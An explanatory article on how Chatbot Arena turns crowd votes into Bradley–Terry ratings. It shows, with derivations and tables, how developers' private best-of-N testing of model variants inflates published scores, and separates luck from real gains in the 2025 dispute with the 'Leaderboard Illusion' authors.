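# Private best-of-N testing and inflated ratings on crowd-vote AI leaderboards

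## How crowd votes become ratings, and what private testing is

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators combine the votes into a rating for each model and publish the ratings as a leaderboard. The site opened in 2023 as a research project of LMSYS, a group with roots at UC Berkeley. Its operators later formed a company, LMArena, which now publishes as Arena. By April 2025, billions of dollars of investment depended on the site's scores, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025).

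A rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck. Suppose a developer submits five copies of the same model under five code names, and each copy collects 1,000 votes. All five have the same true rating, say 1200, which is the score they would reach after unlimited votes from the same population of users and prompts. But the copies might be rated 1187, 1196, 1199, 1206 and 1213. If the developer publishes only the last of these, the public rating is 13 points too high, even though nobody tampered with the votes. In 2025 a dispute began over whether developers gain much from this in practice. The answer depends heavily on how much ratings vary by luck, which follows from how votes are turned into ratings.

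### One battle

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call a single comparison a battle in *Chatbot Arena*. The visitor writes any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, then clicks one of four buttons to vote for model A, model B, a tie, or "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast with the names in view do not count towards the ranking, as Arena's *FAQ* explains, and the site draws a new pair for the next round.

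Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over marks out of ten because a large crowd has no common grading standard. Two people may disagree about what a "7" means and still agree on which of two answers they prefer.

The site picks which two models each visitor compares. In the early design, the operators favored pairs of similar strength, where a vote is most informative because the outcome is hardest to predict. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of roughly 8,000 votes per model. A new model starts with no votes.

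The operators exclude some votes from the rating calculation. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July 2025 they tightened one filter against heavily repeated prompts, which discards around 10% of submitted votes, and another against prompts that try to make a model reveal its name. Since May 2026 they have also turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through and counted the resulting votes, correcting the calculation for two biases they found in those votes.

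### From votes to a rating

The obvious summary of a model's record, its share of wins, depends on whom it happened to face. A mediocre model can win 70% of its battles against weak opponents. Chatbot Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength and derives every win probability from the difference of two strengths. If model A has strength $\xi_A$ and model B has strength $\xi_B$, then

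$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal strengths, A wins with probability one half. The difference $\xi_A - \xi_B$ is the log-odds of a win for A, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. Only differences enter the formula, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

Nobody observes the strengths directly, so the operators estimate them by maximum likelihood. For any proposed list of strengths, the formula gives a probability for each recorded vote. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole record, and the computer searches for the list that makes it largest. Under that list, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If a model has won more often than predicted, its estimated strength must rise until the two numbers agree. A tie counts as half a win and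 half a loss.

The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who can improve over the years. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gives two reasons for the later switch to Bradley–Terry. Most language models stay the same from one week to the next, and the operators have the complete history of battles, so the order of the battles need not matter. The operators reported much steadier ratings after the change.

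The site shows some pairs of models far more often than others, so the fit weights each vote in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing that pair. Without the weights, the most frequently shown pairs would dominate the result.

The formula is a simplification. It implies that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C by a still wider margin, but real votes may not follow that pattern. Chiang and colleagues argue that the fitted strengths remain well-behaved estimates even when the formula is only approximately right, provided that the error calculation allows for the misfit. The estimates then approximate the set of strengths that best summarises the crowd's preferences. A true rating in this sense depends on the population of voters and their prompts, so a model could have a high one and still be worse than lower-rated models at a particular task, such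 as accounting.

The leaderboard converts raw strengths, which would be small decimals, into Arena Scores on the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* derives the conversion, which multiplies the strength by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds a constant. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes multiplying by 400 and adding 1000. The two descriptions agree if LMArena's coefficients are already base-10 log-odds, because dividing by ln 10 converts natural logarithms to base 10. Another arena's fitting code on Hugging Face uses the same convention, with a scale of 400 and a base of 10.

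In points, the win probability of a model with a lead of $D$ becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 51.4%, a 50-point lead to 57.1% and a 100-point lead to 64.0%. A visitor comparing two models 10 points apart would need hundreds of battles, and probably thousands, to notice which was better. But the leaderboard sorts by score, and 10 points can separate one place from the next.

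### How far luck moves a score

We can calculate the chance error for a model that meets only opponents of its own strength, assuming for simplicity that the opponents' ratings contain no error. Each vote is then like a fair coin toss, so after $n$ votes the model's share of wins has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 1.6 percentage points at 1,000 votes.

This has to go onto the rating scale. Near a win rate of 50%, a small change in the win rate produces a change four times as large in the log-odds (the slope of the log-odds curve is $1/[p(1-p)]$, and $p$ is one half). The standard deviation of the estimated strength is therefore $4 \times 1/(2\sqrt{n}) = 2/\sqrt{n}$. Multiplying by 173.7 gives the noise spread, the standard deviation of a measured Arena Score around the true rating:

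$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The noise spread is 11.0 points at 1,000 votes, 7.8 at 2,000 and 6.3 at 3,000. It shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. The scores of the five copies in the opening example are about as scattered as this formula predicts for identical models with 1,000 votes each.

The formula gives roughly the right size for the error, but its first decimal is not reliable. Uneven matches carry less information per vote, though the loss is slight for the rating gaps that matter near the top of the table. The noise spread grows by only 4% against opponents 100 points weaker, but by 74% against opponents 400 points weaker. Ties reduce the spread, because half a win is a less extreme result than a win or a loss. If a fifth of the votes are ties, it shrinks by about a tenth. The weights in the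 fit and the errors in the opponents' own ratings both increase the spread. LMArena's published margins widened when it improved the weighting in July 2025.

### Confidence intervals and ranks

The leaderboard prints a 95% confidence interval beside each score. The interval extends about 1.96 noise spreads to either side, so by the formula above, a model with 1,000 votes would have a margin of about ±22 points, and one with 3,000 votes about ±12. Until July 2025, LMArena calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the votes at random from the record many times, refitting the ratings each time and measuring how much they vary. It now uses a closed-form formula, which gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

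If one reran the voting period many times with new voters and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true rating. This guarantee holds for a model chosen before anyone saw the votes but fails for one chosen because it scored highest, and the margin on the leaderboard looks the same in both cases.

*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, includes an example table with real intervals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124.1, with an interval from 1117.6 to 1130.5. Its variance is 10.9, so the noise spread is 3.3 points. An earlier preview of the same model has a rating of 1097.9 and a much wider interval, from 1082.0 to 1113.8, with a noise spread of 8.1 points.

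The operators also use the intervals to show how certain a model's rank is. Under the present rule, which LMArena introduced after the dispute began, every model gets a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's own. In the worked table, xAI's Grok 4 is third, with a rating of 1093.3 and an interval from 1078.4 to 1108.3. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lies wholly above Grok 4's, so Grok 4's best rank is 2. Seven of the other nine models in the table have intervals that extend above 1078.4, so its worst rank among these ten models is 8.

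The earlier rule, still used in spring 2025, reported only the best rank. LMArena acknowledges that this favoured models with wide intervals, especially new ones, because a competitor's interval is less likely to lie entirely above a wide one. A model with few votes therefore got a generous rank in addition to any luck in its score.

### Private testing

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that its provider (the company or laboratory that develops it) tests on the leaderboard under a code name. Only the provider sees the variant's score. Visitors encounter these variants in ordinary battles, and the code name they see after voting may not indicate who the provider is.

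Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the operators add the variant to the site under a unique anonymous label. They keep it there until it has enough votes for its rating to settle, which means at least 1,000 and typically more, or until the provider withdraws it. They then report the result privately to the provider and remove the variant. A provider may test several variants at once, subject to the site's capacity. Singh, Nan and colleagues, the critics in the 2025 dispute, counted as many as 27 from Meta in a single month.

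Providers can withdraw a model from testing only if it is unreleased. If a private variant's score is disappointing, the provider can drop it, and the public never learns the score. Under the current policy, tests of public models cannot be paused or stopped once they have begun, and the scores are published whatever they are.

At least one model in every battle must also be publicly available, a rule already in the September 2025 edition of the policy from LMArena (2025). Two private variants are therefore never compared directly. Each collects its own votes against public models, so one variant's luck is almost unrelated to another's, and a provider with ten variants has close to ten independent chances at a lucky rating.

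When the provider releases one of the variants, that variant's score goes onto the public leaderboard under the official name. At the time of the dispute the operators published such a score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing, as they stated in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Votes from the private phase thus counted twice over: they helped the provider choose the variant, and they then formed part of its published rating. (LMArena has since begun to mark such scores as preliminary until new votes come in.)

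Besides a score, LMArena gives providers in a private test the conversations that visitors had with their unreleased models. Providers can use these conversations to improve the models. Unlike a lucky score, this can make a model actually better at pleasing LMArena's voters.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes the case against the leaderboard. Both lead authors work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of Cohere, and the paper discloses that Cohere's models compete on Chatbot Arena. Their co-authors include researchers at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. LMArena, on the other side, has a reputation and a business to defend. It sells evaluation services to the laboratories whose models it ranks, a product it launched in September 2025 (LMArena, 2025), and it announced $150 million of new investment in January 2026 (LMArena, 2026).

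The two sides disagree even about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that only a handful of providers knew how to use. LMArena replies that its rules for unreleased models have been public since 1 March 2024 and that any provider can submit as many variants as the site has room for. Both accounts have some support. In the policy of that date, LMSYS (2024) already mentioned models that collect votes without ever appearing on the leaderboard, and the older text of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* invites providers to test unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply to the critics, LMArena promised that a future edition would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants, which suggests that earlier editions had not. An attentive reader could have known about private testing but might not have realized that one company could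 run dozens of tests at once.

LMArena first responded publicly that its policy already prevents providers from reporting just their highest score, because it publishes only the score of the model that a provider releases. Willison found this response disappointing, and he was right that it misses the main point. The rule stops a provider from advertising one variant with another's score, but the provider can still look at all the scores before deciding which variant to release. In the example of the five copies, the developer fully complies with the policy by releasing the copy that scored 1213. Its leaderboard score then includes 13 points of luck until new votes dilute them.

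## Why the best of several noisy scores is too high

The 13 points of luck in the example of the five identical copies were made up, but an error of that size is typical. When five identical copies collect 1,000 votes each, the best one scores on average 12.8 points above its true rating. The excess depends on how many variants the provider tests, how many votes each one gets and how much their true ratings differ. The more they differ, the smaller the excess, even though the best score itself rises.

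### The theorem about the maximum

Singh and colleagues prove a general result in an appendix to their paper. Take $N$ scores, with $N$ at least 2, which are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose that the distribution has a finite mean and that the scores can actually vary. Then the expected value of the highest score is strictly greater than the mean of a single score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, \dots, X_N)] > \mathbb{E}[X_1]$$

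To prove it, let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single score is at most $x$. The highest score is at most $x$ only if all $N$ scores are, and for independent scores this has probability $F(x)^N$. Multiplying a probability by itself cannot make it larger, so $F(x)^N$ is never above $F(x)$. In other words, the highest score is at least as likely as a single score to lie above any given $x$. The difference between the two expected values is the area between the two curves:

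$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, \dots, X_N)] - \mathbb{E}[X_1] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(x) - F(x)^N \right) dx$$

The integrand is positive wherever $F(x)$ is strictly between 0 and 1. If the scores vary, this holds over an interval of $x$, so the integral is positive. If every draw gives the same value, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 and the integral is zero.

For example, suppose each score is either 1190 or 1210, with equal probability, so the mean is 1200. The best of two scores is 1190 only if both are 1190, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected best score is therefore $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1190 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1210 = 1205$. With three scores, it is 1207.5.

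The proof doesn't depend on why the scores vary, so we can't conclude from it alone that the published score is too high. Two variants might both have a true rating of 1200, with luck in the voting moving each score 10 points up or down. The provider then publishes a score that is 5 points too high on average. Or each variant might have so many votes that luck doesn't affect its score, and its true rating is either 1190 or 1210. The provider then publishes an accurate score for what is, on average, a better model. The theorem gives the same 5-point increase in both cases.

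The theorem therefore describes the selection gain, which is the expected difference between the best observed score and the average true rating. It does not determine how much of that gain is inflation, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true rating.

A separate argument shows that average inflation cannot be negative, whatever the variants' true ratings are. The highest score is at least as high as the truly best variant's score, so its expected value is at least that variant's true rating. The winner's true rating cannot be higher than that, so on average the winner's score is at least as high as its true rating. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) includes a similar proof in its study of several models competing on one shared test set.

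The effect has long been familiar in other fields. In decision analysis, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect disappointment. In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is, on average, 0.85 above the true value.

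Statisticians who study online experiments call this the winner's curse, but they use the term for more than one quantity. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two versions. The selective winner's curse compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true mean, so its expected value is what we call inflation. The global version compares the same estimate with the true mean of the best option, which may be a different option. The theorem differs from both because its benchmark is the average option.

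### Identical variants

In the simplest case, a provider submits $N$ copies of one model. The copies all have the same true rating, so the whole gain from selecting the best score is inflation. Singh and colleagues include this case for completeness and regard it as less realistic than testing different variants. It is still useful because it isolates the effect of luck.

Suppose each copy's score is its true rating plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, the noise spread. The inflation is then

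$$\text{inflation} = \sigma_{\text{noise}} \times m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one).

There is an exact integral for $m_N$. For the maximum to land at $x$, one of the $N$ draws must land there and the other $N - 1$ must fall below it. Any of the $N$ draws could be the one on top, which gives

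$$m_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \phi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the probability of a draw below $x$. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version for any order statistic, which is the value at a given place in a sample sorted by size. For two draws the integral is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, but for large samples it has no such simple form and has to be evaluated numerically.

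According to Harter (1961), who computed his own tables, Fisher and Yates published these values to two decimals in 1938 for samples of up to 50, with only four errors, all from rounding. We can also check modern figures against the expected gap between the largest and smallest draws, which is twice $m_N$ because the normal distribution is symmetric. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives this gap as 4.498 for 50 draws, so $m_{50}$ is 2.249.

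Singh and colleagues use a shortcut instead. They write the expected maximum as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, with an equals sign, and describe it as a classical result. It is classical, but it describes what happens as $N$ becomes extremely large. For the numbers of variants that providers actually test, it runs well above the exact value:

| Variants $N$ | Exact $m_N$ | $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ | Excess of the shortcut |
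|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 109% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 54% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 28% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |

The percentages are our arithmetic. The shortcut can never err in the other direction, because $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ is an upper bound on the expected maximum for every $N$. Let $M$ be the maximum and $t$ any positive number. Then $e^{tM}$ is at most the sum of $e^{tX_k}$ over all the draws, and the expected value of that sum is $N e^{t^2/2}$. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, gives $e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \leq \mathbb{E}[e^{tM}]$. After taking logarithms and dividing by $t$, we have

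$$\mathbb{E}[M] \leq \frac{\ln N}{t} + \frac{t}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$.

The bound $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ approaches the exact expected maximum very slowly and is still about 8% too high with a million variants. The leading correction subtracts $(\ln \ln N + \ln 4\pi)/(2\sqrt{2 \ln N})$, which is 0.70 at $N = 50$. A further term adds back Euler's constant, 0.577, divided by $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, or 0.21. The result is 2.31, within 3% of the exact value. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) derived upper and lower bounds on the mean that hold for fixed sample sizes from about seven upwards. For a leaderboard, it is simpler to look up the exact value.

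To get from $m_N$ to leaderboard points, we multiply by the noise spread, which is about $347.4/\sqrt{n}$ for a variant with $n$ votes. The paper's own example has 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. The noise spread is 6.34 points, and the shortcut gives an inflation of $6.34 \times 2.80$, or 17.7 points, as Singh and colleagues report. The exact value of $m_N$ gives 14.3. The following table, again our arithmetic, gives the exact inflation in points for other combinations:

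| Identical variants | 1,000 votes each | 2,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| 27 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 12.7 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 24.7 | 17.5 | 14.3 | 7.8 |

Each extra copy raises the expected best score by less than the one before. At 3,000 votes, the second copy adds 3.6 points, but going from 50 copies to 100 adds only 1.6. A provider can therefore get a good part of the possible gain from luck by testing only a handful of copies.

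More votes reduce the inflation, and unlimited votes would eliminate it, but the reduction is slow. Against opponents of equal strength, a copy with 750 votes should win 375 battles, and the luckiest of 50 copies wins about 31 more than that. With 3,000 votes each, a copy should win 1,500, and the luckiest wins about 62 more. The surplus grows with the square root of the number of votes, so four times the votes doubles the surplus but halves it as a share of the votes. De la Pena and colleagues similarly show that when competitors are equally good, a quarter of the observations produces about half of the winner's eventual surplus.

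### Variants that differ

Companies rarely test 50 copies of one model. Their variants usually differ in training data, training settings or the style of their answers, so some are truly better than others at winning votes. Singh and colleagues represent this by giving each variant its own true rating, which comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, the true spread. A variant's observed score is then

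$$\text{score}_k = \mu + \delta_k + \varepsilon_k$$

where $\mu$ is the average true rating, $\delta_k$ is how much better the variant really is than average, and $\varepsilon_k$ is luck. Both $\delta_k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ have mean zero and they are independent, so their variances add up. The observed scores have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

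and the selection gain is $\sigma_{\text{total}} \times m_N$. The paper's derivation stops at this total. One more step divides it between luck and quality.

Let $d_k = \delta_k + \varepsilon_k$ be the distance of variant $k$'s score from the average true rating. If all we know about a variant is that its score is $d$ points above average, how much of that should we put down to luck? The answer is a fixed share of $d$, equal to luck's share of the total variance:

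$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid d] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}\, d$$

To see why, call this share $\lambda$ and consider the remainder $\varepsilon - \lambda d$. The covariance of $\varepsilon$ with $d$ and $\lambda$ times the variance of $d$ both equal $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, so the remainder is uncorrelated with $d$. Because the quantities are jointly normal, the remainder is also independent of $d$. Its mean is therefore zero whatever the value of $d$, and our best guess for the luck $\varepsilon$ is $\lambda d$.

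The provider picks the winner by looking only at the scores, so the same share applies to the winner. Its expected distance from the average is $\sigma_{\text{total}} \times m_N$. Multiplying this by luck's share of the variance gives the inflation, and multiplying it by quality's share gives the real gain:

$$\text{inflation} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\, m_N \qquad\qquad \text{real gain} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}\, m_N$$

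If the true spread is zero, the first formula reduces to the one for identical copies. If the two spreads are equal, half of the selection gain is luck.

In the paper's example for this case, 50 variants receive 3,000 votes each and have a true spread of 20 points. The noise variance is $6.34^2$, or 40.2, and the true variance is 400. The total spread is therefore $\sqrt{440.2}$, or 20.98 points, and the selection gain is $20.98 \times 2.249$, or about 47 points. Noise accounts for 9.1% of the total variance, so 4.3 points of the gain are inflation and 42.9 are real. The published variant is likely to be much better at winning votes than the provider's average variant, and its score is only slightly too high.

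The next table varies the true spread and keeps everything else fixed. The figures are our arithmetic.

| True spread (points) | Selection gain | Inflation | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 26.6 | 7.6 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 47.2 | 4.3 | 42.9 |
| 40 | 91.1 | 2.2 | 88.9 |

As the variants differ more in quality, the best score rises steadily, but the inflation in it shrinks. Luck can change which variant wins only when the variants are close in quality. When all 50 are equally good, the provider publishes the luckiest. When they are far apart, a mediocre variant with a lucky score still loses to a good one with an ordinary score, so the winner's luck is closer to average.

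Smith and Winkler also found by simulation that expected disappointment falls as the true values of the options move apart. An error in the simulation model made the numbers in their original article wrong, but the pattern held when they recalculated the numbers for their correction to the article (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

For a given number of variants and votes, expected inflation is highest when the variants are identical. The winner's luck can never exceed that of the luckiest variant, and when the variants are identical, the winner is the luckiest variant. With fifty variants and 3,000 votes each, expected inflation therefore cannot exceed 14.3 points, whatever the variants' true ratings are. Outsiders can use this limit even though they rarely know how much the true ratings differ.

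Extra votes also reduce the inflation faster when the variants differ. Going from 1,000 votes each to 3,000 cuts the inflation for 50 identical copies from 24.7 points to 14.3. If the variants' true ratings have a spread of 20 points, it falls from 11.9 to 4.3. This is because the inflation is then roughly proportional to the variance of the noise, which is inversely proportional to the number of votes. For identical copies, the inflation is proportional to the spread of the noise, which falls only with the square root of the number of votes.

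### What equation 7 calls bias

Singh and colleagues' formula for variants that differ, equation 7 in their appendix, is

$$\text{bias} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} \times \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

Apart from the shortcut for the expected maximum, this is the selection gain. The paper calls all of it bias and concludes that the expected inflation grows when variants differ and no longer disappears with unlimited votes. In our terms, the part that grows with the true spread and remains after any number of votes is real gain, not inflation. With a true spread of 20 points and unlimited votes, the best of 50 variants would score 45 points above the average variant, and that entire lead would reflect a real difference between them.

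The label "bias" follows from the theorem, which compares the best score with that of a regular submission, a typical variant chosen without looking at any scores. By that comparison, a provider that submits 50 variants has an advantage of $\sigma_{\text{total}} \times m_N$ over an otherwise equal provider that submits one, and the advantage includes the real gain. The two sides of the dispute disagree about whether the real gain distorts the leaderboard. But "bias" ordinarily means that an estimate is systematically wrong about the thing it estimates, and the part of a score that reflects a real improvement in the model is not an error.

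The paper also slightly miscalculates the bias for a true spread of 20 points, 50 variants and 3,000 votes. It gives about 56 points, but equation 7 gives $20.98 \times 2.797$, or about 58.7. The printed figure is almost exactly $20 \times 2.797$, which is 55.9, so it probably omits the noise term. This error hardly matters, since the exact expected maximum brings the total down to 47 points anyway. Calling the figure a bias matters much more, because someone who took 56 points as the amount by which the published score overstates the model would be too high by a factor of 13.

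Berman and colleagues show that the selective winner's curse minus the global one equals the regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the truly best option. In the same example, the truly best of the 50 variants has an expected true rating 45.0 points above average, and the one the provider picks is 42.9 points above average, so the regret is 2.1 points. The winning score, at 47.2, is 4.3 points above the winner's own true rating (the selective curse) and 2.2 points above that of the truly best variant (the global curse). Votes noisy enough to inflate the score can therefore also lead the provider to pick the wrong variant, though the loss here is small. With identical variants, the regret is zero because there is no wrong variant to pick, so the two curses are equal.

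This distinction affects how far some published results apply. For example, de la Pena and colleagues prove that differences between models can only reduce the selection premium, but they measure that premium against the truly best model. The argument about the luckiest variant gives the corresponding upper limit on inflation.

### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume normal distributions, independent errors and equal numbers of votes. None of these holds exactly on Chatbot Arena.

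The assumption of normal errors is the safest, because a score reflects a thousand or more votes and sums of that many small random contributions are close to normal. With 50 variants, the winner's error is typically no more than two or three standard deviations, where the approximation is still good. The size of the error matters more than its shape. Ties, for instance, make the error smaller. If a fifth of the votes are ties, the inflation for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes falls from 14.3 points to about 12.8. With a true spread of 20 points, it falls from 4.3 to 3.5.

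The assumption that the true ratings are normally distributed is much less safe. Suppose that 45 of a provider's 50 variants are failed experiments and the other five are equally good, 100 points ahead of the rest. The true spread is 30 points, and at 3,000 votes the formula predicts an inflation of 3.0 points. But the failures have no chance of winning, so the winner is the highest scorer among five equally good variants, and the inflation is 7.4 points. Suppose instead that one variant is 100 points better than 49 equal ones. The true spread is 14 points and the formula predicts 5.9 points of inflation, but the best variant practically always wins and the inflation is close to zero. The formula can therefore underestimate or overestimate inflation, because inflation depends on how many variants are close to the top, which the true spread doesn't measure.

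Independence of the errors is nearly right, because private variants never meet each other in battle. They do face many of the same public opponents, though, and if LMArena's estimate of an opponent's rating is off, the scores of all the variants that met it shift together. A shared error raises or lowers every variant alike and does not help the provider to pick a lucky one. If each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation for identical variants becomes

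$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} \sqrt{1 - \rho} \times m_N$$

A correlation of 0.2 would reduce the figure of 14.3 points to 12.8. Selection still inflates the winner's score when the scores are dependent, and de la Pena and colleagues derive their results for models that share every test item. The upper bound $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ also holds, because its proof does not assume independence.

Negative correlation between the errors would raise the expected maximum. If two identical variants were matched only against each other, every lucky win for one would be an unlucky loss for the other. Their errors would have a correlation of −1, and the expected maximum would be 0.80 noise spreads instead of 0.56. The possible increase is much smaller for large groups, because the errors of 50 variants cannot all be strongly opposed to one another. An equal negative correlation between every pair could add at most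 about 1%.

Unequal vote counts increase the inflation, because a score based on fewer votes varies more and tends to be further above its true value when it wins. For example, if two identical variants get 2,000 votes each, the expected inflation is 4.4 points. If one gets 1,000 and the other 3,000, it rises to 5.1 points. Each variant still wins half the time, but the winning score is on average 7.6 points too high when the variant with 1,000 votes wins, and 2.5 points too high when the other wins.

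When there are more than two identical variants, those with few votes are more likely than the others to get the highest score. A provider that compares raw scores and ignores the number of votes will therefore tend to choose the variants whose scores are least reliable. A careful provider would see from the wider confidence intervals that these scores are less certain.

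## Two simulations of private testing and why they disagree

LMArena and its critics, Singh and colleagues, each simulated private testing in spring 2025. Singh and colleagues reported that testing ten variants raises a provider's best score by about 100 points, while LMArena reported an increase of about 11 points for 50 variants. The results are compatible because the critics' variants differ in quality and LMArena's are identical. The 100 points are a real gain, since the chosen variant is better than the average one, but the 11 points are inflation because the scores of identical variants differ only by chance.

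### The critics' simulation

Singh and colleagues simulate variants whose true ratings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1200. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they draw that many ratings at random and keep the highest. They repeat this 100 times and plot the average highest rating against the number of variants. The expected curve climbs quickly at first and then flattens.

As the main text describes it, the simulation contains no votes. The draws are true ratings, which the provider sees without error, so voting luck cannot affect the result and the inflation is exactly zero. The plot's caption fits this reading, since it attributes the rise to the provider's growing chance of finding a model from the higher end of the performance distribution.

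The lift depends on the spread of that distribution, and the paper gives two figures that cannot both come from the same distribution. The summary at the head of the section gives about 100 points for ten variants, while an appendix gives 50 points for twenty. The expected maximum rises with the number of variants tested, so if ten variants yield 100 points, twenty must yield more.

We can find the spread behind each figure by dividing the lift by the expected maximum of the same number of standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten draws and 1.87 for twenty. The first figure implies a spread of about 65 points and the second about 27. Random error in the simulation is too small to explain the difference, since an average over 100 runs is typically off by only a few points.

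The most likely explanation is that Singh and colleagues redrew the plot after LMArena objected to it but left the old number in the text. LMArena's public response refers to "the original plot" and says the two sides were working together to amend the paper's claims. The later conference version doesn't settle the matter. In the abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Singh and colleagues still claim that choosing the best score biases ratings, but they don't say by how many points. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues use a different simulation, of two competing providers. If only one of the two figures is kept, it should be the 50 points for twenty variants.

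The smaller figure is also easier to believe. With a spread of 65 points, the best and worst of ten variants would typically be 200 points apart, and the best would win 76% of its battles against the worst. That could happen if a provider tested small and large models together, but Singh and colleagues describe the usual release candidates as variants with different strengths and similar overall performance. With a spread of 27 points, the best of twenty variants would win about 64% of its battles against the worst, which is still a wide gap for release candidates but not an absurd one.

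Adding votes to the simulation would barely change what it measures. Suppose the total spread of 27 points includes the luck in 3,000 votes per variant, which has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. About 47 points of the 50-point lift would then be real gain, and 3 would be inflation.

### A weaker family that overtakes a stronger one

Singh and colleagues simulate two providers to illustrate the critics' main concern. Provider A's models have a lower average rating than provider B's, but A tests several variants in private and publishes the best, while B doesn't know about private testing and submits a single model. In the simulation, A can still finish above B on the leaderboard.

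Suppose family A has an average true rating of 1200 and family B an average of 1220, with a true spread of 20 points in each and 3,000 votes for every variant. If each provider submits one randomly chosen variant, A scores higher about 25% of the time. If A tests ten variants and publishes the top scorer while B still submits one at random, A scores higher about 69% of the time.

Even so, visitors on average prefer the variant that A published to B's model. A's variant has an expected score of 1232 and an expected true rating of 1229, and B's model has an expected true rating of 1220, so only 3 points of A's expected lead of 12 are inflation. The ranking misleads only readers who take it as evidence about the two companies' models in general. B probably has an even better model that it never submitted, and if it had also tested ten variants, its published model would have had an expected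 true rating of about 1249.

The simulation assumes that B cannot tell its variants apart. Singh and colleagues call B's choice "unguided selection", in contrast to A's "informed selection", but in practice every developer runs its own tests before a release. Suppose B picks one of ten candidates using an internal test whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true ratings on Chatbot Arena. The expected true rating of its choice would rise by about 15 points, to 1235, and B would lead again. The advantage of private testing is therefore the information it adds to what developers can learn by other means. This advantage is largest when Chatbot Arena voters' preferences are hard to predict from other tests.

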